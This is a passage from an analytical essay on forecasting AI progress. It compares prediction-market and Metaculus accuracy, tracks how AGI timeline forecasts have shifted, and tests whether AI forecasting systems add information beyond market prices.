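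Metaculus did somewhat better than Manifold on 64 questions that appeared on both sites. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* reports average Brier scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, where lower is better. The questions weren't chosen at random, and they weren't all about AI.

Evidence is even thinner for the real-money exchanges. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports midpoint Brier scores of 0.103 for Polymarket and 0.192 for Kalshi on science, technology and health questions. These scores come from only about 28 and 37 markets, respectively, and the two exchanges covered different questions, so they can't establish that Polymarket is more accurate, let alone how accurate either exchange is on AI.

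### From short horizons to long ones

Most of the settled forecasts looked ahead three years or less. Within that range, longer forecasts aren't always less accurate. Prieto found no difference between questions that resolved less than a year after closing and those that took about two years. But on Manifold, a few days after opening, a market that would take a year to resolve contained almost no information beyond the overall Yes rate. New Manifold markets are often thin, so this result probably tells us less about a question like Metaculus's on AGI, which has had years of attention.

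*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, to learn which kinds of forecaster deserve the most weight on longer questions. The results so far show how such evidence could change those weights. The four AI results in the tournament clearly aren't independent, since all of them depended on better language models. If together they count as one piece of evidence, a reader who trusted the superforecasters and the domain experts equally in 2022 should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by roughly 3 to 1. If the results were independent, the odds would be 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1.

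That would be a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of benchmark progress, but a much weaker reason to trust them about the distant future. Across all 38 questions in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of any long-term risk, including human extinction. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later.

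In the AI Digest results, those who expected human-level machines sooner did make higher forecasts. But some people with long timelines also expect fast progress on benchmarks and think that benchmarks measure little of what matters, which may help explain the overall result. Epoch AI cites two well-known forecasters as an example. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about what a high benchmark score implies, so another year of scores can't settle their argument.

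The LEAP experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implied that METR's task length would double about every seven months. Suppose that AGI arrives when task length reaches 160 hours, about a month of work. Getting there from 3.1 hours in May 2026 takes 5.7 doublings, which is a little over three years at the experts' rate, or just under two years if the doubling time is really four months. By this rough calculation, the error about the trend moves the date by about 17 months. Someone who thinks that 160-hour software tasks are nowhere near enough for AGI could put the date decades later, and that would still be consistent with the short-run record.

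Questions that ask *when* something will happen have a further problem, because the ones whose events happen early resolve first. In the 2021 review, six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than the crowd expected, which makes the crowd's predicted dates look much too late. The reviewer then checked all 41 date questions, including the open ones. The crowd had thought that five of the events were at least 75% likely to have happened by the time of the review, and only two of them had. Any study that counts only resolved questions about AI milestones will tend to find that forecasters predicted dates that were too late, even if they did not.

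This can't explain the misses on benchmarks, because those questions asked what the score would be on a date fixed in advance. But it does mean that nobody can yet judge the crowds' dates for AGI from the milestones that have already arrived. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to test whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

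## What changes in the forecast date of AGI reveal

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until it does, but we can check how the forecast has moved. If the forecast has the martingale property, nobody can predict its next change from what is already known, and big changes should on average leave forecasters more certain.

### The Metaculus date since 2020

Metaculus opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on 23 August 2020. The system must pass the two-hour Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a collection of knowledge benchmarks. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) note that one unified system has to do all of this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which uses the forecast to sort AI model releases into good and bad news.

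*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds this definition both too strict and too lax. An AI could do most remote jobs and still fail because robotics is lagging. An AI could also pass without being able to do those jobs, because the criteria don't test long projects or new scientific ideas.

According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast in 2020 put AGI 50 years away. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median of 2040 in October 2022. The February 2026 median in the table comes from a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

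| Reading | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | Years from reading to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | about 2070 | | 50 |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2040 | | about 17 |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 5.1 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 7.6 |
| 26 February 2026 | 2029 | April 2033 | | 7.1 |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 4.4 |

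Metaculus also has a question with an easier test, for a "weakly general" AI system. Its median was 2028 in October 2022 and 3 September 2027 in the latest reading, so it hardly moved in almost four years. The gap between the two medians shrank from about 12 years to about three. Most of the change since 2022 has therefore been in how long forecasters expect the harder requirements to take once an AI has met the easier ones.

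The site's forecasts don't fit together perfectly. A smaller group of 357 forecasters expects the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weakly general AI, which is forecast for September 2027. That gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the general AI system. The forecasts could still be consistent, because medians don't add up like averages and a superintelligent AI might lack the robotic skills the general AI system requires.

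### How the date moves without any news

A median date changes even when forecasters learn nothing except that AGI has not arrived yet. In February 2025, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026. If we spread that 25% evenly over the 20 months, about 10.7% fell before the end of October 2025. Those months passed without AGI, so a forecaster with no other news should have dropped that 10.7% and scaled up the rest. The new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of

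0.107 + 0.893/2 ≈ 0.554,

which is around the start of 2032. The actual median at the end of October 2025 was June 2033. So a little over half of the three-year delay needed no bad news about AI progress.

By the same calculation, about 21% of the February 2025 probability had expired by 1 July 2026, the date of the latest reading. The old forecast's median would have moved to the middle of 2033, but the actual median was November 2030. Forecasters had therefore become much more confident of fast progress, even though the published median was seven months later than in February 2025. The even spread probably exaggerates the chance they gave to the first few months, but if only 15% had expired, the old median would still have moved to the autumn of 2032.

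The probability of AGI by a fixed date has the martingale property, because the small declines as time passes balance the chance of a jump to 100%. The median date doesn't. We should expect it to drift later as long as AGI hasn't arrived, which makes its long shift towards earlier dates from 2020 to 2025 more striking.

Forecasts can also become less certain as evidence comes in. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty in its model, the group replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise if AGI started to look further away. That happened on Metaculus, where the range between the 25% and 75% dates widened from 11.5 years in February 2025 to 16.7 years in October 2025. It had narrowed to 8.6 years by mid-2026.

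### The question about 2040

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), posted on Metaculus in December 2016, uses a different test. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same exam questions to a machine and to three physics, mathematics and computer science graduate students from leading universities. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans, and the machine doesn't need a body.

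According to Andrews and Farboodi, the forecast rose and fell until early 2022. It climbed steeply from January to June 2022, with almost no reversals, and rose again after ChatGPT came out that November. By autumn 2023 it was consistently above 95%, and in November 2025 it was 96%.

At 96%, news of AI progress can raise the forecast by at most four points. If a breakthrough convinced everybody that AI would pass this test in 2028 instead of 2035, the forecast would barely change. The question therefore shows little of what forecasters have learned since 2023, and someone who followed only this question might wrongly conclude that they had stopped learning about AI.

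The median also doesn't show some of the disagreement among forecasters. In October 2024 the median on Anthony's question was 97.5%, but the mean was 83.2%. A fifth of forecasters at 20% and the rest at about 98% would produce about that mean. Some of the low forecasters may be sceptics, and others may have forecast years earlier and never updated.

In late October 2025 the general AI question implied roughly a 64% chance by the start of 2040, interpolating between its median and its 75% date. A few weeks later the parity question was at 96%. The questions have different criteria, and either the robotics requirement or the different groups of forecasters could explain much of the 32-point gap. A person who quotes "Metaculus' chance of AGI by 2040" could cite either number.

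### Do the changes match the certainty gained?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of whether a series of probabilities is consistent with rational updating, without requiring knowledge of the outcome. If *p* is the probability of an event, its uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

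The proof takes two lines. Suppose the forecast is *p*<sub>0</sub> today and *p*<sub>1</sub> tomorrow. By the martingale property the average of *p*<sub>1</sub> is *p*<sub>0</sub>, so

E[(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²] = E[*p*<sub>1</sub>²] − *p*<sub>0</sub>²,

*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) − E[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] = E[*p*<sub>1</sub>²] − *p*<sub>0</sub>².

In the earlier example, a 40% forecast will move to 70% with probability 0.4 or to 20% with probability 0.6. The expected movement is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. The uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at either 0.21 or 0.16, with an expected value of 0.18, so the expected fall is also 0.06.

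A forecaster who keeps swinging between 40% and 60% without ever becoming more certain moves too much, which suggests overreaction to news. A forecaster can also move too little. If a forecast climbs from 60% to 96% in 12 steps of three points, the movement is only 12 × 0.03² ≈ 0.011, while the uncertainty falls by 0.202. The forecaster probably should have taken larger steps earlier.

The test requires the probability of a fixed event, so for the general AI question we use the probability that the system arrives by the end of 2030. We estimate it by interpolating between the published quartiles, which gives the following series.

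| Reading | Chance by end of 2030 | Uncertainty | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 52.3% | 0.2495 | |
| End of October 2025 | 36.9% | 0.2328 | 0.0237 |
| Mid-2026 | 50.6% | 0.2500 | 0.0188 |

Forecasters lowered their estimate by 15 points and then raised it by 14. The total movement is 0.0425, but uncertainty rose slightly, by 0.0005, instead of falling. We would expect this pattern from overreaction.

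However, rational forecasts can also follow this pattern. Suppose a rational forecast starts at 52.3%. It must equal the average of the values it could end up at, and none of those can exceed 100%, so the chance that it falls to 36.9% at some point before the question is settled is at most (1 − 0.523)/(1 − 0.369), or about 76%. By similar reasoning, the chance that it then climbs back to 50.6% is at most 0.369/0.506, or about 73%. A rational forecast could therefore fall and recover this way with a probability of up to 55%. The chance of this happening within a year and a half is lower, but the pattern is still only weak evidence against the forecasters.

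The result also depends on the event we choose. For AGI by 2040, the Metaculus medians and quartiles give about 50% in October 2022, then roughly 78%, 64% and 81%. The 78% and 81% require a guess about the shape of the distribution beyond its 75% date. The movement is then 0.127, and uncertainty falls by 0.096. This mismatch is much smaller in relative terms because the chance of AGI by 2040 has mostly moved in one direction.

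Readings several months apart may also misstate the movement. If the forecast rose by 14 points in many small steps, daily data would show less movement than the table does, but they would show more if it went up and down every day. The test becomes useful with many separate questions, where lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. AGI questions on one site aren't separate enough, because the same news moves all of them.

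### Predictable drift or repeated surprises?

The shift in the forecast date from about 2070 to 2030 doesn't by itself show whether forecasters repeatedly adjusted too little or AI progress surprised everybody several times. In the first case, an observer could have predicted the next change.

Extrapolating the drift would have failed in 2025, which is some evidence that the drift was not predictable. Between October 2022 and February 2025, the median moved ten years earlier. At that pace, the median in October 2025 would have been about 2027, but it was 2033. This is only one failure, though it came when the trend looked most reliable.

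The changes around model releases don't show an obvious drift either. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13. If each direction were equally likely, we would see 17 or more earlier moves about 29% of the time.

Around the same 30 dates, the 2040 forecast rose ten times, fell twice and otherwise stayed flat. That split is much more lopsided, as expected near the top of the scale, where a rational forecast should usually rise slightly and occasionally fall a lot. At 90%, for example, nine one-point rises balance one nine-point fall.

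The better evidence for predictable drift comes from machine learning researchers. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, according to 80,000 Hours, they expected that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later, when AI could arguably already do this, they moved the date to 2025, a correction in the right direction but not far enough. Between the two surveys, their median date for AI that beats humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

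*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the move to earlier AGI dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power. This seems a bit too generous, because the forecasters all watched the same few language models improve. One surprise can shift every forecast at once, so the forecasters' agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn on separate information.

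The Metaculus crowd has also changed. The general AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 in mid-2026. 80,000 Hours suspects that the site attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If new forecasters expect AGI sooner than those who leave, the median can move earlier without anyone changing their mind.

### Other AGI forecasts and what they measure

Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had an expected date of 2036 in April 2026, with very little trading. This isn't directly comparable to Metaculus' much earlier median, because Manifold displays an average, and a few very late dates raise an average a lot. If the latest quarter of Metaculus' probability averaged 2054 and the rest averaged 2030, its mean would also be 2036.

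Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* uses the graduate-student exam with an earlier deadline and stood at 74% in May 2026, also on very few bets. Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 was at 44% in the spring. The mid-2026 Metaculus forecast implies a similar 42% for its own test by the same date, but this doesn't show agreement, because the Kalshi contract depends only on an announcement. The long wait for a payout also makes the Kalshi price harder to interpret.

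The Forecasting Research Institute used a different definition of AGI in its June 2026 results from the LEAP panel. It requires a commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the AI must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel forecasts when most of its members will agree that such a system exists.

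The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median year of 2050. People often quote 2050 on its own, but the overall chance of AGI by that year is only 40% (80% × 50%), so the overall median is later. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50% date of 2050 and the 75% date of 2065, or about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

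The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that before 2028 an AI will equal or beat the best human experts at nearly every mental task. The authors assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, which Metaculus and LEAP do not assume.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
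| Metaculus, mid-2026 | One system passes the Turing test, robotics and knowledge tests | just under 25% before 2028, 42% before 2030 |
| Manifold, May 2026 | A machine matches graduate students in a two-hour exam | 74% before 2030 |
| Kalshi, spring 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 44% before 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats strong professionals at desk work, at limited cost | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
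| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no major slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions can explain only part of this spread. LEAP and the AI Futures Project both describe desk work, but the AI Futures Project requires a higher level of skill. LEAP adds a cost limit and requires a majority to agree, and its panellists can allow for regulation. These differences might account for several years of the spread, but it is hard to see how they could explain the gap between a 20% chance by 2039 and a chance of 35% or more before 2028.

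LEAP's panel and the AI Futures Project disagree about the speed of AI progress, however AGI is defined. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. In the spring, the AI Futures Project estimated that task length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from the panel's starting figure of 1.5 hours to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which at that rate would put the milestone in early 2027.

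People also disagree when they use the same definition. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus' criteria gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while the Metaculus crowd gave 50% by 2040. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had spent more time on AI, gave 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. That implies about 47% by 2040, close to Metaculus' 50%.

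Lab leaders rarely specify a test for AGI, so their dates are the hardest to compare. According to 80,000 Hours, in January 2025 they were saying AGI was two to five years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reported one to four years in early 2026. Both ranges cover roughly 2027 to 2030, so the leaders kept their dates while the Metaculus median moved to 2033 and back. They know more than anyone about unreleased models, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they have an interest in sounding optimistic to investors.

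### Does the consensus lead or follow?

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October, even though the scenario *AI 2027*, published on 3 April, described superhuman AI within a few years. In late October, the Metaculus site also carried a TechCrunch headline in which OpenAI's Sam Altman promised a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. If forecasters had simply copied prominent forecasts like these, the median should have moved earlier. It might have moved even later without them, but this is some evidence against strong anchoring.

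In 2026 the consensus started to move before the AI Futures Project announced its first revision of the year, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on 2 April. The consensus median was April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March. The project's revised forecasts were for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

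The Metaculus median moved 29 months earlier between late February and mid-2026, and seven of those months came before the update. The other 22 could be a response to the update, but they could just as well be a response to the evidence behind it, which Metaculus forecasters could also see. The update cited METR's results for new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion a year by early February.

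LEAP's panellists moved in the same direction, but only slightly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of how much a technology matters, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The survey closed on 11 May and the institute published the results on 2 June, so anyone who followed Metaculus would have seen a shift towards faster progress months earlier.

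That suggests one thing the consensus adds is speed. Metaculus members can revise their forecasts on any day, while LEAP took nine months to repeat its question. But the AI Futures Project updates more often than LEAP and gives reasons that a reader can check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates the date of automated coding in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can do, from the speed-up it gives engineers and from company revenue. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave about the same answer. A Metaculus median doesn't show whether its forecasters relied on any of these methods, or on one another.

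Detailed reasons don't guarantee that a forecast will stay stable, however. By November METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

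A 4% surprise shows how much these forecasts still depend on one organisation's measurements, though it doesn't prove the model is bad. It also allows a cleaner test of the consensus than the events of the spring. If the Metaculus median shifted to an earlier date in the weeks before METR's report, its forecasters had probably noticed the acceleration on their own. If it shifted only after the AI Futures Project published its new dates on 10 November, they more likely copied them.

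## Tests of whether a new forecast improves on the market price

The order in which forecasts move is only a hint about which of them adds information. A direct test, on questions with known answers, is whether a mix of the new forecast and the market price scores better than the price alone.

### The weight on the new forecast

Let *m* be the price, *f* the new forecast and *y* the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The mixture is *m* + *w*(*f* − *m*), where *w* is the weight on the new forecast. Its average Brier score is lowest when

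*w* = E[(*y* − *m*)(*f* − *m*)] / E[(*f* − *m*)²],

where E is the average over all the questions. The weight is positive if events tend to happen more often than the price implies when the forecast is above the price, and less often when it is below. Suppose the price is 40%, the forecast is 70% and *w* is one third. Then a reader should expect such events to happen about 50% of the time.

If *D* is the average squared gap between forecast and price, the same weight equals

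*w* = ½ [1 − (*B*<sub>f</sub> − *B*<sub>m</sub>)/*D*],

where *B*<sub>f</sub> and *B*<sub>m</sub> are the Brier scores of the forecast and the price. An equally accurate forecast gets half the weight. A less accurate one still gets some, unless its score is worse by more than *D*. The best mixture improves on the price's Brier score by *w*²*D*.

Adding information to the market price is nearly the same as finding a profitable trade. Someone who knows that 40-cent contracts pay out half the time can profit on average by buying them, at least before fees. So if a forecast made from public information gets a positive weight when combined with the price, that is evidence, before fees, against semi-strong efficiency, the hypothesis that prices already reflect all public information.

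A forecast can get a positive weight without adding any new facts, either by luck or by correcting a known bias in prices. Researchers usually restrict *w* to between 0 and 1, so a worthless forecast will get a positive weight by luck in about half of all samples. The test therefore needs a confidence interval and a score on questions that were not used to choose the weight. Intrade's prices show how correcting a bias can produce a positive weight. Events priced at 80% there happened 87.4% of the time. A program that multiplied the price's log-odds by 1.73 would have forecast 92% for those events and received a weight of about 0.63, using no information about them except the price.

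### Results with and without a gain

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents search the news independently and each gives a probability. A supervising agent runs more searches where they disagree. The system then multiplies the log-odds of the resulting probability by 1.73 to make it more extreme, because language models tend to hedge towards 50%.

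The test covered 322 markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates in each market's life. The AI was less accurate than the market price, but the best mixture of the two gave the AI a weight of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47) and was more accurate than either alone.

Given these scores, *D* must have been about 0.045, a typical gap of 21 points between the AI's forecast and the price. A third of that gap is seven points, so a trader who followed the AI could have earned around 7 cents a contract before costs. Kalshi's fee never exceeds 1.75 cents a contract, though the difference between buying and selling prices would have reduced the profit further.

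Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found no improvement on the market price. They collected 150 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket in September 2026, all due to close within 14 days. Every two days while the questions were open, they recorded the results from four search services. Four AI models then made forecasts from the saved results without seeing the market price. All four were less accurate than the market. A mixture of the market price and the models' average forecast, with a weight of 0.2 on the average, came close to the market's accuracy but didn't beat it.

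A mixture's Brier score is a quadratic function of *w*, so the published scores are enough to estimate the best weight for ForecastGym.

| Test | Questions | Price's Brier score | AI's Brier score | Mixture's Brier score | Best weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, liquid markets | 1,610 from 322 markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
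| Tao and colleagues, last forecast before the event | 144 | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.179 (weight of 0.2) | about −0.1 |
| Tao and colleagues, all forecasts | 144, at up to seven dates | 0.199 | 0.224 | 0.200 (weight of 0.2) | about 0 |

The 0.87 in the second row probably doesn't mean that the system beat the market decisively, because the forecast in that row seems to have contained the market price already. The system's score on these questions improved from 0.085 without the price to 0.075 with the price in its prompt, which shows that the price was useful to the AI.

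The results from the liquid markets and ForecastGym are harder to reconcile. The Bridgewater system chose its own searches and combined ten forecasts, while each ForecastGym model made one forecast from a fixed set of search results. Most of the ForecastGym questions were about sports or culture. The sample is also only 144 questions, which gives the estimated weight a standard error of about 0.2, so a true weight of 0.2 would fit the data. Prices may also have improved between 2025 and 2026, but these two studies can't show that.

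ForecastGym's models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score on standard sports contracts, and almost all of their shortfall against the market came from other subjects. An AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the largest gaps to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while traders put a 99% chance on more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. In another case, the models raised their forecasts as soon as reviews of a new release appeared online, while the market stayed below 50% and was wrong.

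*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that combining an AI forecast with the market probability also beat its other forecasting methods in markets where traders bet on which words a company will use in an earnings call. The study covers only these contracts, so the result may not generalise to others.

### Leaked answers and late prices

A test on past events can't show how well an AI forecasts if the AI can look up what happened. Tao and colleagues reran their searches on 60 questions after the answers were known, with each search service's date filter set to exclude later pages. Depending on the service, the filtered results still practically revealed the answer to between 43% and 92% of the questions. This can happen because a page that previewed a match may later be updated with the final score but keep its old date. One model's Brier score fell from 0.224 on the results saved from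 the original searches to 0.080 on the filtered results that leaked the most, far better than the market's score.

Alur and colleagues had to use searches of this kind for their main test. They estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing all forecasts flagged by an AI judge changed the Brier score on ForecastBench by 0.0002, and assuming a 50% forecast on every heavily flagged question changed it by 0.0007. The gain from mixing was about 0.005, so leakage at that rate would not explain it, though they ran this check on a different set of questions. They also tried the system on live markets, where no leak is possible. On the 64 that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 and the price scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was better. *AI forecasting in 2026* still expresses distrust of claims of parity with top humans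 that are based on past questions.

Models can also learn outcomes from their training data, so *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the Manifold price on the date that data ended. The models' Brier scores (lower is better) were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. For the average of the models, the ratio was about 2.0 against the August 2025 price and 2.7 against the final price, which reflected later news.

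The date of the price matters just as much when the AI has the advantage. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes in its prompt a market price that is ten days old when forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) reports that the old price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the price on the due date 0.077. An AI that looked up the newer price and copied it would seem to improve on the older one by 0.0076, which is more than the whole gain in the Bridgewater test.

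### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

ForecastBench scores each forecast on a market question by taking its squared error and subtracting the squared error of the market price on the forecast due date. A score of zero means the forecast was as accurate as that price. Dominus tested 527 entries this way in August 2026. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate.

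Dominus says the forecasters lost to the price they "were shown", which is a little unfair because the price they saw was ten days older than the one they lost to. Copying the older price would also have scored worse than zero. Measured against that older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a copy.

The superforecasters' median came close to beating the newer price, by 0.017, as did an AI system from the company Cassi, by 0.022. Each would pass at the usual 5% level if it were the only forecast tested. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis, so they deserve more attention than the best two of 527 normally would. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions.

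The institute also ran its own baseline models with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models got almost all their skill from the price, but their changes to it lowered the score.

But a forecast that is less accurate than the price can still improve on it when the two are combined. An entry whose Brier score is 0.01 worse than the price, with a typical gap of 20 points between them, would deserve a weight of 0.375. Some of the 442 entries could be like this. The test is not very informative for an entry that nearly copies the price, because *D* is close to zero. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

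### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) put superforecasters ahead of the best models on ForecastBench. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its view. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*p* = 0.41 for Cassi). Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

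The humans made their forecasts in July 2024, and the comparison extrapolates from those forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts, adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Results from Metaculus, which uses fresh human forecasts, point the same way. In each season of its FutureEval tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). On a yes/no question, a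 score of −20 means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher, in relative terms, while a score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one percent higher. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the site's ordinary members. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, partway through the summer cup, bots held first place and four other places in the top ten (De Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen but still compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. Cup results are also weaker evidence of independent skill than FutureEval, because bots in the cup can see the community forecast once the hidden period ends.

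AI systems can evidently match very good human forecasters on short questions, but it is less clear how often they can correct a market. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did only as well as the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based forecasts.

### Reported profits

Profits would be the most convincing evidence if we could see every trader's results. Alexander met the founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's overall movements. Alexander believes both, but the article includes no audited accounts. It also gives a figure of 100,000-fold for the Kalshi gain, apparently for the same company, although going from $35 to $2 million is a gain of about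 57,000-fold.

People who lose money rarely talk about it at conferences, so successful startups are overrepresented in such stories. This bias matters more for the 25% claim than for the claim of turning $35 into $2 million. If 30 startups with no skill each ran a portfolio for a year, and their returns relative to the market had a standard deviation of 20 points, about three would beat the market by at least 25 points. A trader with no skill who bets at fair prices has at most a one in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Among 200 such traders, the chance that any would do it is below 0.4%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if the account is accurate and complete, but the company may have run several strategies and described only the best.

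ForecastGym's simulated trading avoids this selection problem because it counts every trade. Four models bought whenever their forecasts differed from the price by more than five points. They lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar if they sold two days later. If they held to the end, they lost 4 to 6 cents, which was too little to distinguish from zero. These models were much simpler than a trading company's system, so their losses don't refute the founders' claims.

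Winners' profits come from other traders' losses. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), most users trade against professionals. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of accounts lost money. That result alone doesn't show that the account holders lost to better-informed traders, because most people who buy long shots lose even at fair prices.

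### What cheap forecasts do to prices

Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecast costs a few dollars. If the research cost in the earlier Grossman–Stiglitz example falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the share of discoverable information missing from the price falls from 10.5% to 1%, and the reward for research falls from 0.05 to 0.005 nats. Alur and colleagues similarly note that widespread use of AI forecasters may make later predictions harder in financial markets.

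This assumes that the cheap forecast contains everything the expensive research would have found. Suppose instead that a free AI forecast contains 60% of it, everybody has the forecast, and the other 40% still costs 0.05 to discover. Traders will keep paying for that part until further research is no longer worthwhile, which happens when the price leaves out the same 10.5% of what research can discover as before. The free forecast reduces the share of traders who do research from 29% to 26%, but it doesn't make the price more informative. To improve prices in this example, free AI forecasts would have to contain more than 89.5% of what research can discover, or make the remaining research cheaper.

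The album sales in ForecastGym are an example of what the AI missed. Anyone with access to sales tracking still had information worth trading on.

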